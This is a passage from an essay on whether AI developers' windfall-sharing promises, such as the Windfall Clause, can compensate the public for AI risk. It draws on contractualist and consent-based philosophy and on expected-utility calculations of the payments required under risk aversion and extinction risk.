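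Kumar would permit air travel if airlines take due care and anyone injured by debris has a claim to compensation. Ex ante contractualists can explain part of this condition. If compensation is available, Jeb has better prospects under a principle that includes it, so he can reasonably reject one that doesn't.

Endörfer asks what form the compensation must take. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. One scheme pays that amount to each person hit by debris and nothing to anyone else. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents, which is $500,000 multiplied by one in a million, and nothing more to the injured. Both schemes cost $5 million on average and give each person an expected benefit of 50 cents, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to reject one in favour of the other. If the second scheme paid a dollar, such a person would prefer it. Yet it would be callous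 to tell Jeb, who has lost an arm, that the 50 cents had settled the matter. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why Jeb should receive the $500,000.

They might reply that everyone has a duty to help people in serious trouble, whatever compensation they have already had. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only first aid and a trip to hospital, Jeb still loses his income and goes without a good artificial arm, although others could easily have paid for both. If the duty requires as much help as $500,000 would provide, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, because nobody is left with a severe uncompensated loss. Ex ante contractualism would then lose its main advantage, that it permits more than the ex post view. The second half of this argument is weaker, since an ex ante contractualist might not mind if the rival view became more reasonable.

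Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, holds that people who benefit from imposing a risk must compensate those whom it harms. According to Endörfer, one of Cai's arguments is that people living under a flight path will worry less if they know they would be compensated for any harm. Endörfer replies that most people live with one-in-a-million dangers without much fear, and that a slightly larger payment to everyone could make up for any remaining fear.

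Another reply is that most people dislike risk, so they would rather be guaranteed $500,000 if they are injured than receive the 50 cents. Endörfer says that a large enough certain payment would change their minds, and gives $10,000 as an example. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while paying only the injured would cost $5 million on average, so the people who fund the scheme might object. He answers that contractualists may not add up the costs to different payers, and that each payer's cost could be small. He also points out that compensating the injured could cost more than expected, and need not be cheaper even on average.

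He did not need a figure as high as $10,000. Suppose someone has $1 million, and each halving of her wealth is equally bad for her. If the injury would be as bad for her as losing $500,000, she would give up the guarantee for about 70 cents. Ordinary dislike of risk therefore does little to defend the ex ante view against Jeb's case.

The last reply is to pay everyone 50 cents and also pay the injured $500,000. Endörfer says a flat payment of $1 each would have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person would have no reason to insist on the combined scheme. But such a person would have no reason to oppose it either, so whoever designs the scheme can make both payments without first settling the dispute between the two kinds of contractualist.

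Jeb would do even worse under a windfall share. Suppose the airline had promised everyone under the flight path a dollar in any year when it made a fortune and no debris fell. Once the debris hit Jeb, that promise would lapse, and he would not have even his 50 cents. If 50 cents is a callous response to his injury, the lapsed promise is too.

Endörfer assumes, however, that other people can easily afford to pay Jeb. After an AI disaster, the developer may have no money left, in which case failing to pay would not be callous. The charge of callousness would instead apply to its earlier choice if it promised a share of its profits when it could have insured the public or set money aside, since that promise would leave victims with nothing.

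Suikkanen offers a middle view in which both risks and actual harms give people grounds to complain. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it fires, Smith also has a much stronger objection to the harm. On this view, a share of the windfall could answer the smaller complaint of people who escaped a disaster. If a disaster happened and there was no windfall, the survivors would have both complaints and receive nothing for either.

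### What a guarantee requires

Cai's principle requires a guarantee that victims will be "compensated in such a way that the harm they suffer is reasonably reduced". The principle is weaker than Nozick's definition, which requires full compensation. But a guarantee has to hold in the outcomes where people are harmed, so a windfall share cannot satisfy it on its own. Cai would divide the duty to pay among everyone who benefits from the risk, and thinks this supports social insurance. With AI, the duty could fall on developers, investors, business customers and governments that tax AI profits, some of whom might still be able to pay if a developer went bankrupt.

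Endörfer also considers cases where compensation is not feasible. If compensating the victims would be extremely expensive, the people who would have to pay can object to a principle that requires it, and he thinks the risky activity should generally stop. If money cannot make up for the harm, as with death, he would also stop an activity that is nearly certain to cause it, unless forbidding the activity would cause more harm of the same seriousness. For example, ambulances may ignore traffic rules if speeding kills one person and obeying the rules would kill two. A developer that says its medicines will save more people than its accidents will kill is making a similar argument.

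*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* reaches a related conclusion about risks to a whole society. Compensation can correct an unfair risk only if the damage is reversible. If the damage is irreversible, people have a collective responsibility to regulate the risk fairly beforehand.

Endörfer's strict standard applies only to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. That covers job losses from successful AI, and a windfall share could help compensate for those if enough of the money went to the workers who lost their jobs. But an AI disaster with a 5 per cent chance of happening could hurt billions and would still probably hurt nobody, so it isn't foreseeable in this sense. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount such harms by their improbability. The strict standard therefore applies to falling debris that will injure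 ten people but not to a possible global disaster. This seems the wrong way round. Turning away the survivors of an unlikely disaster would surely be as callous as turning away Jeb.

### Paying people without asking them

No one asked the girl in Azerbaijan whether she accepted the risk. The philosopher Peter Railton argued against Nozick that, without consent, compensation becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". On this view, a developer that endangers people and then pays them treats their safety as something it can buy without asking.

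Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, develops the objection by separating two ideas in Nozick's definition. One is that compensation leaves the victim no worse off. Hayenhjelm objects that this would allow people to exploit the poor, since a wrongdoer could mistreat anyone poor enough and still leave them better off by paying for food and schooling. A worldwide scheme would face this danger. A payment of $1,800 would change far more lives in a poor village than in San Francisco, but that does not entitle a developer to expose the villagers to more danger.

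The other idea is that a person who is indifferent between being left alone and being harmed with compensation would not mind being harmed and compensated. Hayenhjelm replies that not minding is different from agreeing. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate for the moment, but nobody may cast her vote for her on that basis. She is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. This objection applies strongly to AI, since few of the people exposed to its risks have had much chance to learn about them.

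Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can right a past wrong if it expresses sincere regret and an intention not to repeat it. A company that pays in advance for risks it intends to take cannot offer that. Endörfer accepts part of this objection. He imagines a rule that would let anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as they paid for any injury. He thinks this would be wrong even if the payment fully made up for the injury.

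McCarthy gives consent a smaller role. He thinks people should normally seek it before infringing someone's rights, unless asking would be too difficult, as it often is when a small risk falls on many people. Nobody could ask eight billion people individually. But he also thinks some risks are so high that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good makes them permissible without consent. People who think AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone could reasonably count it among these risks.

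According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern*, people can be said to have consented to a society-wide risk if background conditions are fully just and the risk is well understood. Neither condition holds for AI. An elected government could approve a project on its citizens' behalf, which is at least closer to consent than a payment, but the girl cannot vote in California.

The objection means that a developer cannot treat a windfall promise, however generous, as permission to take the risk. It does not show that one form of payment is better than another, because insurance and cash in advance can also be imposed on people without asking them.

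### A fair return for bearing risk

A defender of windfall sharing could describe it as a fair return for the risk people bear, rather than as compensation. This reading fits what Bostrom and colleagues say about the girl, which is that she should receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well. On this reading, the Risk Compensation Principle would still require something more if things turn out badly.

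Hayenhjelm gives some support to this approach. She argues that the main role of payments for risk is to share the benefits and burdens of the risk more fairly. Suppose everyone agrees that nuclear power is worth the risk, but some people live much closer to the plant than others. Society can pay those who live nearby for bearing more of the danger, without regretting its decision to build the plant.

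A merchant voyage shows how a return differs from compensation. Several people lend a captain their boats in exchange for a share of the profit from the cargo. If the voyage succeeds, each of them should receive that share. If the boats sink, they get nothing under the agreement, and the profit they might have had does not compensate them for the boats. They may still think the terms were fair, because they knew the danger and chose to take part.

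People exposed to AI risk have not made that choice, and neither example shows that a developer may force a risk on them in return for a share. But once a developer has imposed the risk and made a fortune, it would be unfair for its shareholders to keep all the gain. Everyone's safety was at stake, so everyone has some claim to the profits, including people who were never harmed. The payment need not equal anyone's expected loss, so this standard is easier to meet, but it is also harder to say how large the share should be.

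The fair-return reading is the most convincing case for a windfall share by itself, because it does not depend on the payment reaching the victims of a disaster. Those victims would still have a claim to compensation for the harm, and a developer that describes its windfall promise as a fair return has not yet said how it would meet that claim.

| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on a windfall share |
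|---|---|---|
| No worse off in prospect (McCarthy) | A benefit worth at least as much, on average, as the risk costs | Passes if the share is large enough |
| No worse off in fact (Nozick's definition, judged ex post) | Full compensation for everyone who suffers harm | Fails after a disaster without a windfall; could pass for workers who lose their jobs in a success |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick, Kumar) | Principles that nobody could reject because of their prospects | Can pass, though Kumar also wants compensation for the injured |
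| Ex post contractualism (Endörfer) | Compensation for harms that someone is nearly certain to suffer | Fails unless the money reaches those people; unclear for an unlikely disaster |
| Objections to both risk and harm (Suikkanen) | An answer to people's complaints about the danger and about the injury | Can answer people who escape, but not survivors of a disaster without a windfall |
| Guaranteed compensation (Cai) | Certainty that victims will receive enough to reduce their harm reasonably | Fails on its own |
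| Consent (Railton, Hayenhjelm) | Agreement from the people at risk | Fails, as does any other payment imposed without asking |
| Fair return | A fair part of the gains for people who bore the risk | Passes if the share is fair, but leaves victims' claims unmet |

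## How large a windfall share must be when victims survive

Jeb's lost arm is a serious objection to judging compensation by people's prospects, as McCarthy does. If we accept that standard anyway, we can calculate how large a windfall share must be, and for anyone who dislikes risk it can be very large.

### A woman with 100 to lose

A woman has 100 units of wealth and faces a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would cost her 80. She would survive with 20 left.

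To compare her prospects, we need a measure of how much a given amount of wealth is worth to her, which economists call utility. A common choice is the natural logarithm of wealth, under which equal percentage changes matter equally, so going from 20 to 40 is as good for her as going from 100 to 200. Her utility is 4.605 with wealth of 100 and 2.996 with 20. The disaster would divide her wealth by five and so lower her utility by 1.609, the logarithm of 5. A 10 per cent chance of it lowers her utility by 0.161 on average, and compensation has to make up that loss.

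An insurance-like payment does so by paying her 80 after the loss. She has 100 whatever happens, and the payer spends 8 on average.

She keeps an upfront payment in both cases, so its size *x* must satisfy 0.9 × log(100 + *x*) + 0.1 × log(20 + *x*) = log 100. Solving numerically gives an *x* of about 13.1.

She receives a windfall share only if she is spared. Assume for now that a windfall is certain in that case, so she has a 90 per cent chance of receiving *w*. Then 0.9 × log((100 + *w*)/100) must equal 0.161. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.179, which is the logarithm of 1.196, so *w* is about 19.6.

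| Payment | Her wealth if spared | Her wealth after the loss | Average cost to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Insurance-like: 80 after the loss | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| Upfront: 13.1 | 113.1 | 33.1 | 13.1 |
| Windfall share: 19.6 if spared | 119.6 | 20 | 17.6 |

Before she knows whether the disaster will happen, the three payments are equally good for her, yet the windfall share costs more than twice as much as the insurance. Under logarithmic utility, the value of one more unit of money is 1 divided by the wealth she already has. An extra unit is worth 1/20 to her after the loss and 1/100 if she is spared, so it is worth five times as much after the disaster. The windfall share pays her only if she is spared, when she needs the money least. The upfront payment's cost falls in between because she has the money whether or not the disaster happens.

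### When the windfall is uncertain too

AI might also produce neither a disaster nor a windfall. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster and *q* the probability of a windfall, and assume the two never happen together. The share must now satisfy *q* × log((100 + *w*)/100) = *p* × log 5, which gives

*w* = 100 × (5^(*p*/*q*) − 1).

If the chance of disaster (*p*) is 10 per cent and the chance of a windfall (*q*) is 30 per cent, the share must be about 71. If a windfall is only as likely as the disaster, the share must be 400. If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance O'Keefe and colleagues assumed for one firm, the share must be about 977 million.

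That last figure is so large because *p*/*q* is an exponent. Each time the ratio rises by one, the wealth she needs after a windfall is multiplied by five, so a ratio of 10 means ten fivefold increases. If her wealth of 100 stands for $10,000, her share would be about $98 billion. Paying that to eight billion people would take several million times the world's annual output.

This number needs qualifying before it can fairly be held against the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the 1 per cent, which they call optimistic, as one firm's chance of a windfall, but the 10 per cent here is the risk from all AI development. The promise required depends only on the ratio of the risk to the chance of a windfall. A firm with a 1 per cent chance of a windfall that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster would need to promise her just 17.5. If every developer signed, *q* would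 be the chance that any of them earned a windfall, which could be far above 1 per cent. The 977 million is what one firm would have to promise if it alone had to compensate people for the whole industry's risk.

Even with a better ratio, risk aversion raises the share required. The developer with a 20 per cent chance of a windfall and a 5 per cent chance of disaster would owe a risk-neutral person a quarter of her possible loss, or 20 in this example. Someone with logarithmic utility would need about 50.

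A developer could fairly reply that successful AI might make her richer without any payment. Suppose cheaper goods and better medicine are worth as much to her as a doubling of her wealth, and they arrive in the same 30 per cent of cases as the windfall. These benefits then give her 0.208 on average, more than the 0.161 she needs, so the developer would owe her nothing by this standard. If they have only a 1 per cent chance of arriving, they give her 0.007 on average and barely reduce what the developer owes.

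### The rule for efficient risk sharing

Economists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s how people should divide risks among themselves. Arrow (1964), in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, first published in French in 1953, imagined elementary securities that each pay one unit of money in one outcome and nothing in any other. Any financial claim is a bundle of these securities, and a windfall share contains only those that pay in windfall outcomes.

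An allocation is efficient, in Arrow's sense, if no other would make everybody better off. Karl Borch, who studied how insurance companies share risks with one another, proved the condition for efficiency in 1962, though Borch (1985) says in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* that Arrow's earlier work already contained the result. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026) states in modern terms that, for people who dislike risk, an allocation is efficient if and only if the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities (the value to each of one more dollar) is constant across outcomes. If a dollar is worth five times as much to you after a disaster but only twice as much to me, we can both gain by changing our agreement so that I pay you more after a disaster and less otherwise.

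Borch notes that if one party is indifferent to risk, that party should carry all of it. Suppose the developer's shareholders are indifferent to risk. They could replace the windfall share of 19.6 with 9 in cash now and a promise of 80 after a disaster. This would cost them 17 on average instead of 17.6, and the woman would have 109 whether or not a disaster happened. Both sides would gain, so the windfall share is inefficient.

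The comparison changes if the disaster also ruins the payers. Insurance of 80 requires someone with 80 left to pay it. After a worldwide loss, each remaining dollar may be much more valuable to the payers, so the average cost of 8 would understate the burden of promising to pay then. With the windfall share, the woman has 119.6 if spared and 20 after the loss, so a dollar is about six times as valuable to her after the disaster. A windfall share on its own is therefore efficient only if a dollar is also at least six times as valuable to the payer after a disaster as after a windfall. This might be true of an AI company's shareholders, but it is much less plausible for a government or insurer that still has money.

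A windfall share can also be efficient when the victims lose their wealth because AI succeeds. If the woman loses her 80 in the windfall outcome because the winning firm's machines now do her job, a windfall share of 80 insures her against the whole loss and costs 8 on average.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this case. (AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification.) In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI stocks pay more when this happens, so they partly hedge the loss. If such an advance has a 1 per cent chance each year and no chance of causing extinction, investors in the model pay twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI stocks as for others. They cannot buy full protection because some AI wealth is closed to outsiders, as Bostrom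 and colleagues also warned. A windfall share could cover some of the remaining loss. In Chen's model, the hedge becomes less valuable as the chance of extinction rises, because the stocks pay nothing if extinction occurs.

Borch's version of the rule assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is far from true of AI. Disagreement probably makes a windfall share harder to negotiate. Suppose the public sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of a windfall, while the developer puts these chances at 1 and 90 per cent. The public needs a windfall share of 71, which the developer expects to cost it 64. But the developer expects a promise to pay 80 after a disaster to cost it only 0.8. An optimistic developer should therefore find it cheap to insure the public, provided it could actually pay after a disaster.

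*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out that infinitely many ways of sharing a risk satisfy the efficiency rule, so the rule does not determine who should be rich. One of these ways could leave the woman with 50 in every outcome and the shareholders with the rest. She has a claim to at least 100 only because of a standard of compensation like McCarthy's.

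### What $49 a year would offset

The Windfall Clause's worked example gives each person about $49 a year. For someone who is indifferent to risk and certain to receive the windfall if spared, this offsets roughly a 1 per cent chance of losing $4,900 a year, because a 99 per cent chance of gaining $49 balances a 1 per cent chance of losing about 99 times as much.

Both assumptions are generous. If the windfall is no more likely than the disaster, a $49 share offsets only a 1 per cent chance of losing $49. If the woman has logarithmic utility and the disaster would permanently cut her income by 80 per cent, a certain $49 a year offsets a 1 per cent risk only when she lives on about $3,000 a year or less. Someone who lives on $30,000 would need about $490 a year.

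The company that earned 20 per cent of gross world product would owe about $1,800 per person. On the same generous assumptions, that would offset a 1 per cent chance of losing $178,000 a year. Few people earn that much, so a windfall of this size, if nearly certain, could more than compensate most people for a small risk.

If everyone faced the woman's gamble, with a 10 per cent risk to their income, each person who was spared would need 19.6 per cent more income, and the total would be about a fifth of world income. At the Clause's illustrative rates, a single firm would owe that much only if its profits exceeded 45 per cent of gross world product. In the worked example, the firm's profits are just under 2 per cent of gross world product.

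### Stronger dislike of risk

Logarithmic utility is a fairly mild assumption. Economists measure how strongly people dislike risk with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, utility is −1 divided by wealth. The woman's utility is then −0.01 with 100 and −0.05 with 20, and no amount of wealth can raise it above zero.

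That ceiling matters more than any other number in the calculation. A 10 per cent chance of the loss gives her an expected loss of 0.004. A windfall can add at most 0.01, so a 30 per cent chance of one gives her an expected gain of at most 0.003, and no share is large enough to compensate her, even an infinite one. A windfall would have to be more than four times as likely as the disaster before any finite share could.

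| Relative risk aversion | Insurance after the loss | Upfront payment | Windfall share, 90% chance | Windfall share, 30% chance | Windfall share, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent to risk) | 80 | 8 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 800 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 80 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 71 | 977 million |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 80 | 27.4 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

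The insurance column stays the same because insurance removes the loss, so the woman's attitude to risk doesn't matter. The upfront payment rises slowly as she becomes more risk-averse. The windfall share she needs starts small, but no share is large enough at higher levels of risk aversion that economists still consider ordinary. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' preference for striking results, they found an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The evidence therefore does not settle whether the woman needs 71 or cannot be compensated by a windfall.

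According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), enough consumption can raise utility without limit if risk aversion is 1 or less, but utility has a ceiling if risk aversion is above 1. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, which weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction, Jones (2023) finds that even infinite consumption brings a fairly small gain when risk aversion is 2 or more. A defender of windfall sharing therefore cannot assume that a large enough windfall would make up for any risk.

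Very large windfalls make it easier to fund compensation. In one of Chen's examples, AI multiplies output by ten, but the typical household's share of output shrinks so much that its consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27 per cent of the proceeds wasted, would still leave the household consuming three and a half times as much as before the advance. This is a strong argument for sharing windfalls with people whom successful AI has made poor, but sharing would not help the woman in the table, because her loss comes without a windfall.

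### Poorer people

With logarithmic utility, people who face the same chance of losing the same percentage of their wealth need windfall shares that are also the same percentage of their wealth. Someone with 10 who might lose 8 needs 1.96, a tenth of what the woman with 100 needs. An equal payment to everyone therefore does far more for the poor. It could compensate a farmer in Malawi for a risk but fall well short of compensating a Californian who faces the same proportional risk.

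If the disaster costs everyone the same amount instead, poor people need a larger share than rich people. With the same 10 per cent chance of losing 80, and a certain windfall if there is no disaster, someone with 1,000 needs a share of only 9.3, little more than a person indifferent to risk would need. Someone with 85 needs 31.4, because the loss would leave her with 5. As the loss approaches everything she has, the required share grows without limit. A windfall might therefore be unable to compensate a person living close to subsistence, even for a loss that is small in dollars.

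Poverty can also make a bad offer attractive. Jones notes that people with low consumption gain more from each extra dollar and so would accept larger gambles, even with their lives, to reach a much higher standard of living. Their willingness would not entitle a developer to impose the gamble on them, and a scheme that paid the minimum each person would accept would pay the poorest people the least.

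### What people accept in practice

Some jobs are less secure than others, so wages offer some evidence about the price of financial risk. Moretti (2000) found that seasonal farm jobs, which carry a much higher risk of unemployment than similar permanent ones, paid a premium of 15.5 per cent of the average wage. *Compensating Wage Differentials and the Duration of Wage Loss* used American data on injuries and unemployment, and found that nearly all the extra pay was for longer losses of income, and hardly any was for more frequent losses of the same average size. This fits the woman's example. A worker can live off savings for a fortnight, but after six months without pay each dollar matters a great deal.

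Wages are an unreliable guide, though. *Unemployment risk and wage differentials* (2015) observes that workers in insecure jobs often earn less than apparently identical workers in secure ones, and shows that this can happen even in a model where all workers are the same. So a worker who accepts low pay for a risky job may still mind the risk.

Experiments allow a more direct test. Brown, Imai and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates of how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains of the same size. The average before statistical adjustment was 1.97, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). If the woman weighs each unit lost as heavily as 1.97 units gained and is otherwise indifferent to risk, she needs a windfall share of 17.5 when a windfall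 is certain if she is spared. That is close to the 19.6 from logarithmic utility. When the chance of a windfall is 1 per cent, however, she needs about 1,600, compared with 977 million under logarithmic utility. The two methods give similar results only for moderate payments, so the 977 million should not be read as a prediction of what a real person would demand.

The answer also depends on whether researchers ask how much someone would pay to avoid a risk or how much she would have to receive to accept it. Logarithmic utility makes the woman's two answers similar. She would pay up to 14.9 to remove the danger and accept 13.1 upfront to bear it. Real answers often differ much more. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) found that the gap between what people demand and what they would pay is wider for public goods and things not sold in markets than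 for ordinary private goods. The gap is narrower when people have experience valuing the thing in real markets. Safety from AI is a public good that people have no experience buying, so the gap could be wide.

A researcher also cannot work out what people would accept from what they would pay. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues asked 4,000 American adults to value lotteries, with real incentives, and found that the two amounts were at best weakly correlated. If people have a right not to be put at risk, as McCarthy holds, the relevant amount is what they would accept, and a survey of what they would pay for AI safety could badly understate it.

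All this evidence concerns risks that people more or less understood and could usually refuse. A farm worker who takes a seasonal job knows roughly how often the work stops and can look for a permanent one. People exposed to AI don't know even roughly how large their risk is, and they can't refuse it.

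## Deaths and human extinction, where no payment reaches the victims

The woman with 100 to lose always survived her disaster, so money could still help her afterwards, but it can't if the disaster kills her. McCarthy's Incurable Cancer case, which Handfield and Pisciotta retell, illustrates the difference. Scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. She will die early if she gets the cancer and will probably live a long and happy life if she doesn't, but for some time nobody will know which will happen.

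If scientists accidentally expose a woman to a small extra risk of death, a court that waits to see whether she dies may be unable to compensate her, because no award makes up for dying. But she might have accepted the risk beforehand for a reasonable sum. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that the scientists could pay her that sum immediately, though they add that paying someone after an accident may differ from buying her permission in advance.

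### Known and unknown victims

A risk of death can therefore have a price even though the death has none. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that governments should not rely on that price. He starts from a test economists use to judge public projects, which asks how much money would fully compensate each person who loses and how much each person who gains would pay for the benefit. If the gains are larger, the winners can pay the losers and nobody ends up worse off. But if the project will kill someone at once, and she can't leave the money to anybody, no finite sum is enough to compensate her, so any project that causes a death seems to fail the test.

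The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this result by pricing the risk of death instead of the death itself. When a project starts, usually nobody knows who will die, and people will accept a modest sum for a small risk of dying.

Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of their ignorance. If a computer put the victims' names in a sealed box, the government could compensate everyone cheaply while the box stayed shut, but no sum would satisfy the people on the list once someone opened it. Mishan's method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of them at random and count the cost as zero. The government knows that somebody will die, so Broome concludes that it should judge the project by the deaths rather than by what people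 would accept beforehand. Gould and Thaler describe a similar conflict in medicine, where society's preferences change once it knows who is sick, even if it always knew how many people would be.

This is a strong objection to paying everyone a little for deaths that are bound to happen. If hundreds of millions of people take medical advice from an AI system, its mistakes will almost certainly kill some of them, and a small dividend to every user would not make up for those deaths.

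Extinction is different because it has no unlucky minority. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, either everyone dies or nobody does. Unlike the government in Broome's examples, the developer can't know that there will be victims, so it isn't exploiting people's ignorance in the same way. The sealed box is still relevant, though, because whether an AI system would turn on people may depend on features it already has, and testing might reveal them before release. A developer that skipped the tests and paid people for the risk would be choosing not to look for those features.

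Broome does not conclude that deadly projects are always wrong. He compares money to roses. No number of roses could compensate someone for a major loss, but that shows only that roses are a poor way to measure the loss, not that every project causing it is bad. Money is a poor measure of death for the same reason. A developer that can't compensate the people it might kill would have to justify the risk in some other way, for example by the number of lives its work would save.

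### Why someone might want the money only if she lives

Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, ask how much insurance a sensible person would buy on something money can't replace, such as her health or her child's life. They assume a fair price, meaning that her premium equals the average payout. She should then buy cover until an extra dollar would be worth as much to her after the loss as without it. This means insuring a replaceable car for its full value, but full cover is usually too much for something irreplaceable, because losing it can make her miserable without making money more useful to her.

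She might insure only the income she would lose. In one of Cook and Graham's examples, a household insures each member for what they contribute financially, plus funeral costs. It would not want to insure a dependent child, and would even prefer a bet that paid out if the child lived.

Money may be of no use to a person after her death. Cook and Graham point out that she might therefore buy an annuity, which pays her only while she is alive, instead of life insurance. Suppose someone has 100 units of wealth, logarithmic utility and a 10 per cent chance of dying, and cares a quarter as much about money left to her relatives as about money for herself. At fair prices, she would arrange to have 108 if she lives and to leave 27 if she dies. If she had nobody to leave money to, she would arrange to have 111 if she lives and to leave nothing if she dies.

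This reasoning favours windfall shares. The woman who lost 80 needed money most after her disaster, when a windfall share would not pay her. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay insurance or to spend it. If a developer owes someone without dependants compensation for the risk of extinction, it can do no better than to pay her in the outcomes she survives, unless it pays her early enough to enjoy the money first. The condition for efficient risk sharing implies the same, because a dollar is worth nothing to her if everyone is dead. The mismatch between payment and harm is therefore a much weaker objection to windfall shares for extinction than for a survivable disaster.

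But she would want payment whenever she survived, and a windfall share pays only when a firm has made a fortune. She might also survive because AI companies had failed, or live through a smaller disaster that left her poor. A dollar would be worth more to her in those outcomes than in a world that AI had made rich, so she would want some of the money moved to them. The practical argument for tying payment to a windfall is that somebody then has the money to pay.

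The dead still get nothing. The developer can use her preference to decide when to pay her, but the promise does not make her better off if she dies. A windfall share could be the best available compensation for the risk of extinction without compensating for the harm itself. Anyone who judges the deal ex post, as Broome does, will say that it leaves the victims uncompensated.

When a disaster kills many people but not everyone, payments can still help the victims' heirs. Suppose a disease designed with AI kills 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population. For any one person, this is no worse than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since her chance of dying is one in ten either way. Jones treats the two alike in *The A.I. Dilemma*, while noting that many people think extinction is worse. But they differ greatly for someone designing payments, because the disease would leave orphans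 and widowed parents who badly needed money. Most of the dead would have wanted to insure their earnings for these survivors. If the disease also wiped out the developers' profits, a windfall share would pay the families nothing.

Lastly, the objection from consent still applies. Someone who buys an annuity decides how much of her own money to stake on surviving, but people exposed to AI risk make no such decision.

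### How much a survivor would need

Paying survivors may be the right approach and still cost an enormous amount. How much depends on the value of being alive compared with the value of being richer. Jones gives death a utility of 0 and sets the average American's present consumption at 1. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 the average person consumes in a year, so a year of life at present consumption is worth 6 units.

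Suppose first that utility is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. For a person to accept a 10 per cent risk of death, 0.9 × (6 + ln *c*) must equal 6, her current utility. Then ln *c* is 0.667 and *c* is about 1.95, so she would have to consume almost twice as much for the rest of her life. The woman who faced the same chance of losing 80 per cent of her wealth needed only 19.6 per cent more, because that loss lowered her utility by 1.6 units, while death lowers it by 6.

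Now suppose that utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2. Life at present consumption is still worth 6 units, but no amount of consumption can make it worth more than 7. For a 10 per cent risk, 0.9 × (7 − 1/*c*) must equal 6, so *c* is 3 and her consumption must triple. If the risk is one in seven, even infinite consumption would only just compensate her, because a six-in-seven chance of a life worth at most 7 units is worth at most 6 on average. Above one in seven, no windfall is large enough.

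| Risk of death | Consumption needed if utility is 6 + ln *c* | Consumption needed if utility is 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times present | 1.06 times present |
| 5% | 1.37 times | 1.46 times |
| 10% | 1.95 times | 3 times |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 20% | 4.5 times | No amount is enough |
| One in three | 20 times | No amount is enough |

The payment has to grow much faster than the risk. When the risk rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the extra consumption she needs grows about 15-fold under the first formula and 31-fold under the second. Broome (2022) explains part of the reason in *How to value a person's life*. As her risk of death rises, she is less likely to live to spend the money, so each promised dollar is worth less to her. He compares valuing the risk in money to measuring with a rod that keeps changing length.

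All these figures assume that everyone who survives receives the windfall. If people might survive without one, then under the second formula no share is large enough unless a windfall is more than six times as likely as death. The developer with a 20 per cent chance of a windfall and a 5 per cent chance of disaster would not meet this condition if its disaster killed everyone. Under the first formula, it would have to raise each person's consumption to about 4.5 times its current level.

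The one-in-seven limit applies to an average American, and the second formula doesn't work as it stands for poorer people. If someone consumes half as much, the formula values her life at 5 units and raises her limit to two in seven. It also implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which is absurd. If we assume instead that each person's life is worth six times her own consumption, the limit is one in seven for everyone.

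Today's economy could not double everyone's consumption. But if AI multiplied world output by ten and one firm's profits were 40 per cent of the new total, the firm would owe about 17 per cent of the new output at the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, or 1.7 times what the world produces today. Shared equally, that would be enough to compensate a person of average income for a 10 per cent risk of death under the first formula, provided she was certain to receive the windfall if she survived.

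### Faster growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Jones uses the same two formulas to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, numbers he made up for illustration. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a 10 per cent rise in consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. Once it reaches ten, another year of AI is no longer worthwhile.

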